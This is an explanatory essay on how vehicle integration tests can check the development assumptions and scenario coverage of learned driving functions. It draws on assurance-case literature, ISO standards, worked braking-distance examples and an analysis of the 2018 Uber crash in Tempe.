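# Vehicle integration tests for learned driving functions: checking development assumptions and whether critical scenarios were trained adequately

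## What vehicle integration tests are asked to show

A vehicle integration test runs one part of a driving system with the sensors, software and brakes of a complete vehicle, and testers judge that part by what the vehicle does. A learned driving function is a part of a driving system, or the whole system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. When testing one, engineers also want to find out whether the training covered the situations in which a mistake can injure someone.

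### Training data in place of a specification

An engineer could program an emergency brake to apply full force when the radar detects an object ahead that the car would reach in less than 1.4 seconds. This rule may be wrong, but it is written in the code, so a reviewer can ask why the limit is 1.4 seconds, a tester can try values on either side of it, and a tool can record which lines of code the tests ran.

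Nobody knows how to write a rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Developers instead collect images, pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians, and adjust the millions of numbers in a neural network until its boxes land close to the human ones. The labelled images together then define what counts as a pedestrian. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) concluded in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* that the training data hold the specification of such a function. They added that developers learn nothing useful about the function from code coverage or coding guidelines, because its behaviour sits in large matrices of numbers.

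A gap in the training data is a gap in the specification. Unless they check, people are less likely to notice that wheelchairs are missing from a million photographs than from a requirements document. When a wheelchair user crosses the road, the network produces an output as it would for any other image, without reporting an error. That output may be right, since a detector trained only on people walking might pick out a head and shoulders well enough. But the data doesn't specify what the network should do in this case, so someone has to test what it does.

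In a 2019 follow-up, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues pointed out that machine learning is useful for perception because it can work out a function that nobody can specify in detail. The missing specification is also one source of uncertainty in any argument that the resulting function is safe.

### The claim of 2017

In their 2017 paper on highly automated driving, where the driver may take their hands off the wheel, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed that a manufacturer could argue for safety with an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Their example is a camera-based object detector in a collision avoidance system.

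The top claim in their case is that the remaining risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. (A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in what developers specified or in what the technology can do, as opposed to a broken part or a software bug.) The claim rests on development assumptions, which are statements that must be true for the safety argument to hold; the paper groups them into assumptions about the environment, about the inputs and about the potential of the learning method. Under the top claim stand five narrower ones, each ruling out one cause of insufficiency:

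- The developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflect it.
- The function keeps working when the world drifts away from the training data, for instance as the look of vehicles and pedestrians changes over the years.
- It behaves uniformly within critical classes of situations, so that two nearly identical images do not get opposite answers.
- It tolerates the differences between the computers that trained it and the hardware and software in the car.
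- It tolerates changes in the system around it, such as a new lens or a different mounting height for the camera.

As evidence for the claims, the paper discusses the coverage of the training data, explanations of what the network has learned, estimates of its uncertainty, black-box tests and measures at run time. It mentions vehicle integration tests in a single sentence under black-box tests, calling them an "essential part of the assurance case". It describes their purpose as validating all the assumptions made during development, including whether the developers understood critical scenarios well enough to train the function adequately. A critical scenario is a situation in which wrong behaviour by the function can lead to harm.

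That last clause goes back to the first of the five narrower claims. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warned that critical situations can remain "undertrained in the final function" because they may be rare or too dangerous to record. A scenario class is a group of traffic situations that developers expect to make the same demands on the function. A class is undertrained if the sensors and the method could have supported the required behaviour but training did not produce it.

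The paper does not set out a test procedure. It specifies no number of runs or pass mark, gives no advice on choosing between a test track and a public road, and has no rule for what to do after a failure. It concedes that test driving alone cannot demonstrate the required performance before release, and it calls for additional evidence from scenario coverage, statistical extrapolation, field observations, component tests and simulation. It predicts that this evidence will require entirely new verification techniques.

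The claim is also very demanding. Taken literally, "all assumptions" includes some that no staged test could settle, such as how often children run into the road in a given city. A test of braking and steering would also have to reveal something about what the developers understood, perhaps years earlier.

### An invented emergency brake

The braking example illustrates the difficulty with an invented emergency brake for city traffic at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. A learned detector marks the pedestrians in each image from a single forward-facing camera and estimates where they are. A radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects ahead. A conventionally programmed planner compares the two outputs and orders full braking when both place a pedestrian in the car's path.

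City traffic, the speed limit and the lighting are part of the system's operational design domain, which ISO 21448 defines as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function (ISO, 2022).

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m every second. If full braking begins half a second after a pedestrian comes into view, the car travels 6.9 m before it brakes. It then decelerates at 8 m/s² on a dry road and travels another 12.1 m, so it needs 19 m to stop. If the detector takes half a second longer, the car is still moving at about 38 km/h when it reaches a pedestrian who stepped out 19 m ahead.

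The two detectors could be hard to tell apart on recorded images, because at 20 images per second the delay amounts to ten missed images, or 0.01 per cent of a test set of 100,000.

### From understanding to vehicle behaviour

Between what the developers understand and what the car does there is a chain of five links:

> understanding of scenarios → data requirements → dataset → trained behaviour → vehicle behaviour

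Any of these can break while the other four hold. Take children who run out between parked cars at dusk.

Suppose the developers studied accident reports and listed children on foot as a critical scenario, but never thought of children on scooters, who arrive faster and standing upright. The data requirements follow the list, the dataset meets the requirements, and the detector learns what the dataset contains. The car brakes for every pedestrian the detector reports, but still brakes too late for a child on a scooter. This gap in the developers' understanding is the hardest kind to find, because a test set drawn from the same list omits the same scenario. Hold-out scenarios (test scenarios kept away from everyone who selects training data or tunes the function) help only if someone with a different list wrote them.

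A team can fully understand a danger and still write data requirements that don't cover it. For example, it might order 5,000 images of children and 5,000 images taken at dusk, and receive both without a single image of a child at dusk. UL Solutions, a certification company, describes a simpler case in which an insufficient specification leaves one kind of animal out of the training data, and a vehicle later meets that animal on the road.

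Suppose the requirement now correctly names the combination, and the dataset includes 5,000 images of children at dusk. Out of habit from an earlier project, the labellers left out anyone more than half hidden, so the dataset does not meet the requirement. Training treats an unlabelled child as background, so those images train the network to ignore children it should detect.

Training can still be inadequate when the labels are correct. It usually minimises the average error over the whole dataset, and 5,000 images out of two million are only 0.25% of the data. A network can therefore miss most of these children with little effect on its average error.

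Finally, the car may brake late even if the detector marks the child in every image. The planner waits for the radar to confirm the detection, but the radar has merged the child's weak echo with the strong echo of the parked car beside it. A break in any of the first four links can leave a scenario class undertrained, but here the training was adequate, so more images of children would not help.

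The reverse also happens. The detector misses the child in two images out of ten, but the planner makes up for the missed detections by following the child's movement over time, and the car stops where it should. ISO has a general model for both patterns. A circumstance in a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates a weakness in one element of the system. That element then gives a faulty output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle either alone or together with faulty outputs from other elements. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the weakness is the poor accuracy of perception.

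A clean stop on the track is weaker evidence of adequate training than it looks, because other elements may have compensated for the detector's errors. Nor does a collision with the dummy by itself show that the training data was inadequate.

### Verification and validation, component and vehicle

Verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether a product that meets them is fit for its purpose. ISO 21448 describes validation as assurance, from examination and tests, that the system will achieve its acceptance criteria for the hazards with sufficient confidence. If a requirement is that the detector find 99 per cent of pedestrians within 40 m in a set of labelled images, counting how many it finds is verification. If the requirement omits children on scooters, the detector can still pass, and only validation might expose the omission. The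 2017 claim uses the word "validate", which matters because the tests check the assumptions from which the requirements came.

The usual kinds of test differ in how much of the real situation they include. A component test examines the learned function alone, usually on recorded and labelled data. It is cheap and exactly repeatable, so developers can rerun the same images after every change. With recorded data, however, the function's output cannot affect the next image.

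In a closed-loop test, the function's outputs change what it senses next. When the car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road. Recordings from gently driven cars contain few images like that, so the training set and the component test may both lack the view that the detector has to work with during hard braking. A system-level vehicle integration test, with the complete vehicle in motion, produces that view even if no one anticipated it.

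Field tests take the vehicle into real traffic, where nobody stages the situations. They can reveal things that no one anticipated, but critical scenarios rarely occur in them.

ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction. It places the verification of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system under the evaluation of known scenarios, and covers unknown scenarios in a separate clause. The 2017 claim covers both. Repeated runs of a known scenario can show whether training was adequate for it, but showing that the developers' list of scenarios was too short requires a scenario that isn't on it.

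### What the standards cover

Three ISO documents cover the subject. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from hardware failures or systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for the parts of vehicle systems that use AI.

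The number of standards that apply depends on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a learned estimator of battery charge, but notes that a system with complex sensors also needs ISO 21448. The braking example has a camera and a radar, so all three standards apply to it.

The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 lists component testing, integration and safety validation separately, but these entries refer to the "AI system", by which ISO means the AI elements within the vehicle's system. Passing tests at that level does not show that the complete car would pass. The wording may also change, since ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

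ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, but it does not supply the detailed instructions that the 2017 paper left out. According to its introduction, the uses of AI in vehicles vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. Whoever decides whether the emergency brake has passed will therefore need to derive the pass mark from that project's own argument, starting with its assumptions.

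## Writing assumptions so that a vehicle test can refute them

A development assumption gives testers a pass criterion only if some test result would contradict it. Suppose the safety argument for the emergency brake says that "the training data represent city traffic well", and the car then hits a dummy on the test track. The developers can reply that the data represent city traffic well overall, and nobody can prove them wrong. But if they had written that the detector marks an adult in dark clothing at 25 m in all 20 approaches at night, a single miss in those approaches would refute the assumption.

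Refutation is a sensible aim because tests can seldom prove that a combination of components meets its specification, but they can show that it doesn't (Pretschner and Gregor, 2023, *Understanding Integration Testing*). A single failed approach refutes the claim about the 20 approaches. If all 20 succeed, the claim stands, but the next approach could still fail.

### Four kinds of assumption

One of the three groups of assumptions in the 2017 paper concerns the operational profile, meaning the kinds of object the car will meet and how often. A 2018 paper reprinted in Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024) gives the example of firefighters, whom both the specification and the dataset might leave out. A team that decides it doesn't need images of firefighters is assuming that the detector will still recognise them as people.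 A track test with a dummy wearing a helmet and a reflective coat could easily refute this assumption.

Another group of assumptions covers the attributes of the inputs. The 2017 paper gives the example that the camera has enough resolution to detect a person at 100 m with the required accuracy. This group also includes the assumptions that the glass is clean, the headlights work and the camera doesn't shake. Recorded test images reflect the glass and headlights of the car that recorded them, so a complete vehicle is a better place to check these assumptions.

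The paper's remaining group of assumptions concerns the potential of the learning method, meaning that the chosen kind of network could meet the requirement given the right settings and data. This is hard to refute, because after every failure someone can say, perhaps correctly, that the network needs more data. The team can make the assumption testable by predicting beforehand, for instance, that doubling the number of images of children at dusk will cut the misses by a quarter. If two doublings change nothing, the team has a reason to doubt the method. That evidence comes mostly from training runs, though, and a vehicle test adds little to it.

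The 2017 paper has no separate group for assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, but it mentions two in passing. A distance requirement on the detector implies that the car can react in time to a person detected, say, 10 m ahead. An error-rate requirement implies that other parts of the system will catch enough of the detector's mistakes. Neither assumption holds for every car. With the latency, braking and margin used below, a car can stop for someone detected at 10 m only if it is travelling at 26 km/h or less. These assumptions should have their own group because they are the ones integration tests are best at refuting.

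### Contracts between components

The 2017 paper recommends design by contract. For each component, the developers write down what it needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees if it gets that. If the needs go unmet, the guarantee lapses. In the braking example the contracts might look like this:

| Component | Needs | Then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Clean windscreen, street lighting or headlights | 20 sharp images a second, each delivered within 0.05 s |
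| Detector | Those images | Marks every pedestrian within 25 m, taking 0.1 s per image and never missing the same person five times in a row |
| Planner | The detector's marks and a radar echo from the same place | Orders full braking within 0.2 s |
| Brakes | An order to brake, and enough grip | Reach a deceleration of 6 m/s² within 0.15 s |

Each guarantee has to cover what the next component needs. The radar echo is needed, but no row in the table guarantees it. The four delays add up to half a second, and no single team is responsible for that total and no component test measures it.

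According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a team that updates a learned component may not have to verify the whole system again if it can show that the new version satisfies the same contracts and interface obligations. But the paper also describes contracts as insufficient if the meaning of the data changes between components.

The camera in the braking example sits behind the windscreen, 1.8 m back from the front bumper. If the detector reports distances from the camera and the planner treats them as distances from the bumper, the car stops 1.8 m too far forward, even though both components pass their own tests. Pretschner and Gregor trace many integration problems to assumptions like this, such as how to interpret a number, which developers leave implicit while carefully documenting the interface itself. They suggest keeping lists of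 recurring integration faults and testing for them. For the emergency brake, a list might start with the point distances are measured from, the units, and how old the data is when it arrives.

The contracts also depend on each other in a circle. The planner relies on the detector, which relies on a steady camera, but the camera tilts when the planner brakes hard. Checking the table row by row won't show whether the contracts hold together, so someone has to test hard braking in the car.

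### The assumption record

The entries under "needs" are assumptions, and each should get a record with six fields. For the grip that the brakes rely on, the record could read:

- Statement: on every road in the operational design domain, the car can brake at 6 m/s² or more.
- Reason: the braking team measured this on dry and damp asphalt with new tyres.
- Claim that depends on it: a car whose detector marks a pedestrian at 25 m stops 2 m short of that person.
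- Observation that would refute it: an average deceleration below 6 m/s² in any full stop from 50 km/h.
- Test: ten full stops on wet asphalt with tyres worn to the legal limit.
- Owner: the head of the braking team.

The stated reason is often the most revealing part of the record. Here the measurements covered only dry and damp roads, while the statement covers every road in the domain, and a reviewer can see that gap just by reading the record. The observation that would refute the assumption has to be written down before the test, because afterwards people easily find reasons to discount a particular stop. The detector team depends on this assumption but has no means of testing it, and an assumption in that position can end up without an owner.

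The 2018 paper in Gauerhof's thesis lists targets such as "Environment is sufficiently well known". No stop on a test track would contradict the word "sufficiently", so this target has the same problem as "represent city traffic well". It still makes sense as a heading for a project's own records, and the paper does ask developers to make their assumptions about the environment explicit.

### Where the 25 metres come from

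The detection distance in the table follows from a short formula, in which v is the speed, t the total delay, a the deceleration and m the margin left in front of the pedestrian:

> distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + m

At 50 km/h the vehicle again travels 6.9 m during the half-second delay. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 m, and a 2 m margin brings the total to about 25 m. The earlier calculation allowed 8 m/s² on a dry road, so the developers have been fairly cautious.

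On a wet road the same car might brake at only 4 m/s². Braking then takes 24.1 m, and the total rises to about 33 m. If the detector still marks the pedestrian at 25 m, as required, the car hits them at about 25 km/h.

The requirement "mark every pedestrian within 25 m" doesn't mention the road, so the detector team can meet it without learning that it contains an assumption about grip. Once a wet-track test has refuted that assumption, the project can require detection at 33 m, limit the car to 42 km/h in the rain, or remove wet roads from the operational design domain. Adding training images without changing the requirement would not solve the problem.

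The same number also depends on the assumed delay and speed. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 m, and driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds about as much as the wet road does.

A published example shows why the derivation belongs in the record. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof et al., 2020) derives requirements for a car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h. The car must detect pedestrians from 50 m, on the grounds that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces its speed by roughly 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and, averaging 30 km/h, covers only 25 m. The other 25 m would allow for a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking, but the justification doesn't mention one. The discrepancy is on the safe side here. But if someone reused the 50 m for a faster car, believing that it contained no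 margin or margin for something else, the distance might be too short.

### Missed images and missed people

The detector's contract also rules out missing the same person in five images in a row. Suppose a component test finds that the detector misses pedestrians in 10 per cent of images. This score isn't enough to tell whether the detector can meet the contract, because it doesn't show how often the detector misses the same person in consecutive images.

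If a detector misses pedestrians 10% of the time and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses the same person in five given images is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If it instead detects 90% of pedestrians in every image and never detects the other 10%, perhaps people in long dark coats, the chance for a randomly chosen pedestrian is 1 in 10. A test with 1,000 pedestrians and five images of each would count about 500 misses in both cases, so the scores would be about the same.

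The truth probably lies between these extremes, but even an intermediate case is not very reassuring. Suppose that for nine in ten pedestrians the detector misses 5 per cent of images, and for the rest it misses 55 per cent. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance of five misses in a row is about 1 in 200, or 500 times the figure for independent misses.

Misses in successive images were never likely to be independent, because the images are only a twentieth of a second apart. In that time the car moves 0.7 m, while the pedestrian's coat, posture and the streetlight behind them stay the same. If the detector misses five images in a row, a quarter of a second, just as the pedestrian comes within 25 m, the car starts braking 3.5 m too late and hits the person at about 15 km/h, even on a road with good grip. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, the car does not brake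 for them at all.

Gauerhof and colleagues had the same difficulty wording their requirement that the detector miss no object in more than 1 in 5 frames. They justified it partly by noting that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. At their camera's 30 frames a second, a detector could miss a pedestrian in six consecutive frames every second and still average 1 in 5, but the next component could not ignore a gap that long. The requirement works if it applies to every five consecutive frames, so a record should state whether the developers meant that or an average.

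Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, proposed a more careful way of linking the detector's errors to the vehicle's behaviour. They pair a pattern of errors over time with a driving scenario in which that pattern leads to a crash. One pattern covers all drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 m in at least 30 per cent of the frames. Engineers have to work out, by analysis and experiment, which patterns are dangerous in which scenario. This takes a lot of work, but it gives testers a quantity that they can read from the vehicle's logs and that is relevant to whether the car stops.

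In the braking example, any five consecutive misses of one person within 25 m would refute the assumption. If misses were independent, the team would be unlikely to see such a sequence in a few hundred images. The test needs dummies that differ in size, clothing and posture, because repeating it forty times with a single dummy samples only one pedestrian.

### When one network does everything

Contracts need boundaries between components, and some driving systems have very few. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end designs, which replace the separate modules with a single learned one. An end-to-end emergency brake would turn camera and radar data into a braking command. It would contain no list of pedestrians to check for misses, so the detector's row in the table would not apply.

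Only a requirement such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" remains. The 2017 paper warned that requirements on end-to-end functions are necessarily more abstract, which makes it harder to set measurable criteria. The assumption about grip is now implicit in the training drives, which took place on certain roads in certain weather, and nobody had to write down the figure of 6 m/s². A vehicle test can still refute "the car stops for pedestrians on wet roads", but it gives much less indication of what to fix.

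*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, however, describes end-to-end systems as typically simpler, with fewer components. Fewer components leave fewer places for two teams to disagree about where a distance is measured from. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) names error propagation between modules as one reason the field has moved towards joint training, though it lists interpretability and verifiability among the remaining challenges.

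The same survey describes a compromise in which developers keep separate modules but train them together to improve the final driving plan. It says this design preserves safety and interpretability. Developers can at least inspect what passes between the modules, although joint training might change what those outputs mean. If underestimating the distance to pedestrians by half a metre makes the planner brake at a better moment, training may well reward the error. The output would still be labelled "distance", and a contract that relied on the label would be wrong.

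Researchers are trying to adapt contracts to this situation. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites recent work that uses data to define the interfaces of learned components, so that safety approval can still proceed module by module. According to the paper, the current method is likely to reach its limits in fully autonomous driving, where it would have to account for circular reasoning.

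*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems is still mainly benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed. It predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car is driving. This would bring back a boundary between components, because engineers can write an ordinary contract for a conventional monitor that overrides the network when the radar detects an obstacle. That contract would have to state how hard the car can brake.

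### What a vehicle test cannot settle

On a test track, the testers decide when a child-sized dummy runs into the road, so the results don't show how often real children do this.

For each dangerous pattern of errors, the safety case of Salay and colleagues contains separate claims that limit how often the scenario occurs, how often the pattern occurs and how often a crash follows. Suppose a child runs out once in 10,000 hours of driving, and track tests suggest that the car fails to stop in 1 case out of 100. That makes one collision per million hours. If children actually run out once in 1,000 hours, there will be ten times as many collisions, even though the track results are still correct.

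Driving on public roads can test assumptions about frequency only for common events. If an event happens once per 100,000 km on average, a test fleet that covers 10,000 km has about a 90 per cent chance of never encountering it. The record for an assumption about frequency should therefore list another source of evidence, such as accident statistics or traffic recordings, and perhaps monitoring after release.

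However many runs succeed, a vehicle test cannot confirm that the developers have considered every kind of pedestrian or show what people will be riding in ten years.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also reconstructs the software's behaviour in enough detail to identify the assumptions behind it.

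The system gave each object a class and then, usually, a goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as standing still. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only while it continued to classify the object as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

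It never classified the woman as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
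| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time. But each time the system reclassified her, it lost the record of her sideways movement. Once it had gathered a little history again, it used this to predict that she would travel along the neighbouring lane.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of impact, travelling at 72 km/h. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 m left and needed about 40 m. The system then delayed braking for one second, as designed, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

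That pause rested on an assumption about the operator. The car's factory-fitted emergency brake might have braked in her place, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Switching off the emergency brake removed a layer of protection, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not replaced its full capabilities.

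Taken literally, the assumption that people cross at marked crossings could have been refuted without a vehicle test. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing elsewhere. The company trained operators for this, but its software had no goal for such pedestrians. If a record had named "a person crossing away from a marked crossing" as the refuting observation, and someone had been responsible for it, the operators' experience might have reached the software's developers.

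Such an assumption isn't necessarily a mistake. Two years later, Gauerhof and colleagues also assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, to keep their example concrete. They wrote the assumption down, so anyone who wants to reuse their requirements on an ordinary street can see that it doesn't hold there.

The less obvious assumption was that the fallback would be good enough, meaning that the system would recognise a person on foot and keep recognising them for long enough to predict their path. A vehicle test could have refuted this, but it would have needed a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing, with the car approaching at 72 km/h and its emergency logic unaltered. With a plain pedestrian dummy, the system might have kept the classification "pedestrian" throughout, and the car might well have stopped. The testers would also have had to log the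 class and the predicted path as well as the distance at which the car stopped.

Such a test was feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. With its factory emergency brake working, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's own simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, had similar results. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

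Uber changed its software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and kept an object's history when the object's class changed. It also removed the one-second pause. Uber reported that, in a simulation with the sensor data from the crash, a September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which changes made the difference.

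## Tracing critical scenarios into the training data

The circumstances of the Tempe crash were individually ordinary. People push bicycles, cross roads away from marked crossings and go out after dark. A team would have had to think of all three together before it could look for training images of the combination.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find such scenarios. In their model, a complete critical scenario needs both a triggering condition, such as glare, and a situation in which the resulting wrong output can hurt someone, such as a short gap to the car in front.

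They also distinguish two reasons why developers might not know about a scenario. Either the developers have never thought of one of its factors, or they know every factor but not what happens when several coincide. A computer can search combinations of known factors, but it can't vary a factor that nobody has named.

### Known, unknown, hazardous, harmless

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. For the emergency brake, the areas might contain these examples:

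| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses by day and the car stops | A child runs out at dusk and the detector marks them late |
| Unknown | Someone crosses on stilts and the detector happens to mark them | A child crosses in a cardboard robot costume and the detector marks nobody |

(The scenarios in the bottom row stopped being unknown when someone wrote them down, of course.)

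Developers try to eliminate both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They identify unknown scenarios through analysis, driving and testing. They can then make a known hazardous scenario harmless by improving the training data, lowering the speed limit or narrowing the operational design domain. Extra training images sometimes help with an unknown scenario too, but only by chance.

A scenario's place in the table depends on the software as well as the road, so a new release can make a scenario hazardous again even if the developers dealt with it years ago.

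### Where the list comes from

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. The emergency brake would act too late if the detector marked a pedestrian late, which might happen if the person barely stood out from the background, like someone in a dark coat in front of a hedge at dusk. Zhang and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which engineers list the hazards for the vehicle, identify how each function's output could be wrong, and draw a tree of the outside conditions that could cause each error. They found only six papers that derived scenarios by reasoning from knowledge in this general way.

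Computer vision experts can do something similar for images by listing visual hazards. They consider everything between the light source and the camera chip and ask what happens if there is too much or too little of it, or if it is in the wrong place. For example, too much sun behind a child leaves only a silhouette, a wet road reflects the child upside down, and a poster on a wall can show a pedestrian. The list doesn't depend on a particular detector, so later projects can reuse it. But experts tend to think of images that people find difficult, and a network may fail on one that people find easy.

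Accident records contain things that experts forget. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still calls them a primary source of ground truth for safety-critical events. Several of the studies in the 2021 review group accidents by recorded features and take one typical scenario from each group. If the police form has no box for scooters, this method cannot separate scooter accidents from pedestrian accidents.

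Most accident records also describe the mistakes of human drivers, and software makes different ones. One method in the review addresses this by running the automated function in the background while a person drives. The function receives the sensor data but has no control over the car, and the developers look for moments when it would have acted differently from the driver. This way, they can find situations that are risky for the software but trivial for a person.

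Automated search needs a more exact description of a scenario than "a child runs out between parked cars". Engineers turn this description into parameters with ranges, for example a child moving at 1 to 5 m/s who comes into view 10 to 40 m ahead of the car. Choosing one value from each range gives a single scenario that a simulator can run. A program can choose the values at random, or it can use the result of each run to move towards values that bring the car closer to a collision. About 55 per cent of the methods that Zhang and colleagues reviewed produce individual critical scenarios for use as test cases.

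The search needs a sensible criterion for which collisions to look for. At 50 km/h the car needs at least 19 m to stop under emergency braking, so it will hit a child who appears 10 m ahead whatever the detector does. One program in the review counted every collision as a success, including some that the researchers later blamed on the pedestrian. Other programs look for collisions that the car could almost have avoided, which are more useful for finding a slow detector.

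Programs can test camera functions by adding blur or rain to existing images, or by giving one image to several similar networks and looking for disagreement. Disagreement may point to a factor nobody had listed, because developers don't have to specify the error in advance. The review found no study of this kind that checked whether images or scenarios that were critical in simulation were also critical on the road.

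Since then researchers have turned to generative AI. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* describes using large language models to generate scenarios more efficiently, and cites work that applies ChatGPT to safety analysis. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys the generation and analysis of scenarios with large pretrained models, including those that work on images. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) cites a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, that creates whole simulated driving environments.

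A language model trained on many descriptions of streets could well suggest children on scooters to a team that had forgotten them. The team still has to test whether a given detector has trouble with scooters. A list of 10,000 generated scenarios is also not necessarily broader than a list of 100, since most of the entries may be variations on the same few ideas.

### From a scenario class to a data requirement

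Suppose the list for the emergency brake now includes the class "a child comes into the road from between parked cars". The team should use this entry to decide which images to order, and someone should later be able to trace those images back to it.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to be able to trace the requirements on a dataset to the safety requirements on the AI system. Those safety requirements must trace to a requirement from the rest of the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure such as a triggering condition. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The example is a road sign detector for a car on British roads.

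Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. An analysis of the vehicle translates this into requirements to detect stop signs within 80 m in 95 per cent of images and to limit false detections and position errors. The detector must then reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across a stated range of conditions, and the data requirements follow from those conditions. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit.

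The team first chooses the factors that matter. For road signs, Hawkins uses rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. For the child, the team might choose how the child moves, the light, how much of the child the parked cars hide, the clothing and the state of the road. If the team is unsure whether a factor matters, it can vary that factor alone. For example, if the colour of the parked cars makes no difference to the detector, the team can leave it out.

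Each factor then needs a range, divided into levels. In Hawkins's example, rain can be absent, low, medium or high. The ranges should come from the operational design domain and not from whatever images the company already owns. Two people looking at the same image should also agree on its level, so "dusk" needs a definition, perhaps the hour after sunset. For the child the levels could be:

- movement: on foot, on a scooter or on a bicycle
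- light: day, dusk or night
- visibility: whole body, half the body or less than half
- clothing: light or dark
- road: dry or wet

Three factors with three levels each and two factors with two levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The team can exclude any that cannot occur, but here all 108 are possible.

No formula gives the right amount of data for each combination, but counting images is clearly misleading. A child who stays in view for three seconds appears in 60 images, so the 5,000 images of children at dusk in the earlier example might show only 83 children. The team should count separate encounters instead. If it starts by requiring 50 encounters for each combination, it needs 5,400 in total.

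The team won't get enough encounters with children from ordinary driving. At the rate assumed earlier, one child every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need almost 15 years, even if the encounters were spread evenly over the combinations. The team will have to stage most encounters with dummies or actors on a closed street, and perhaps generate others by computer. It can then train once with half of the data and once with all of it. If the full set leads to clearly fewer misses than half does, the class probably needs more data.

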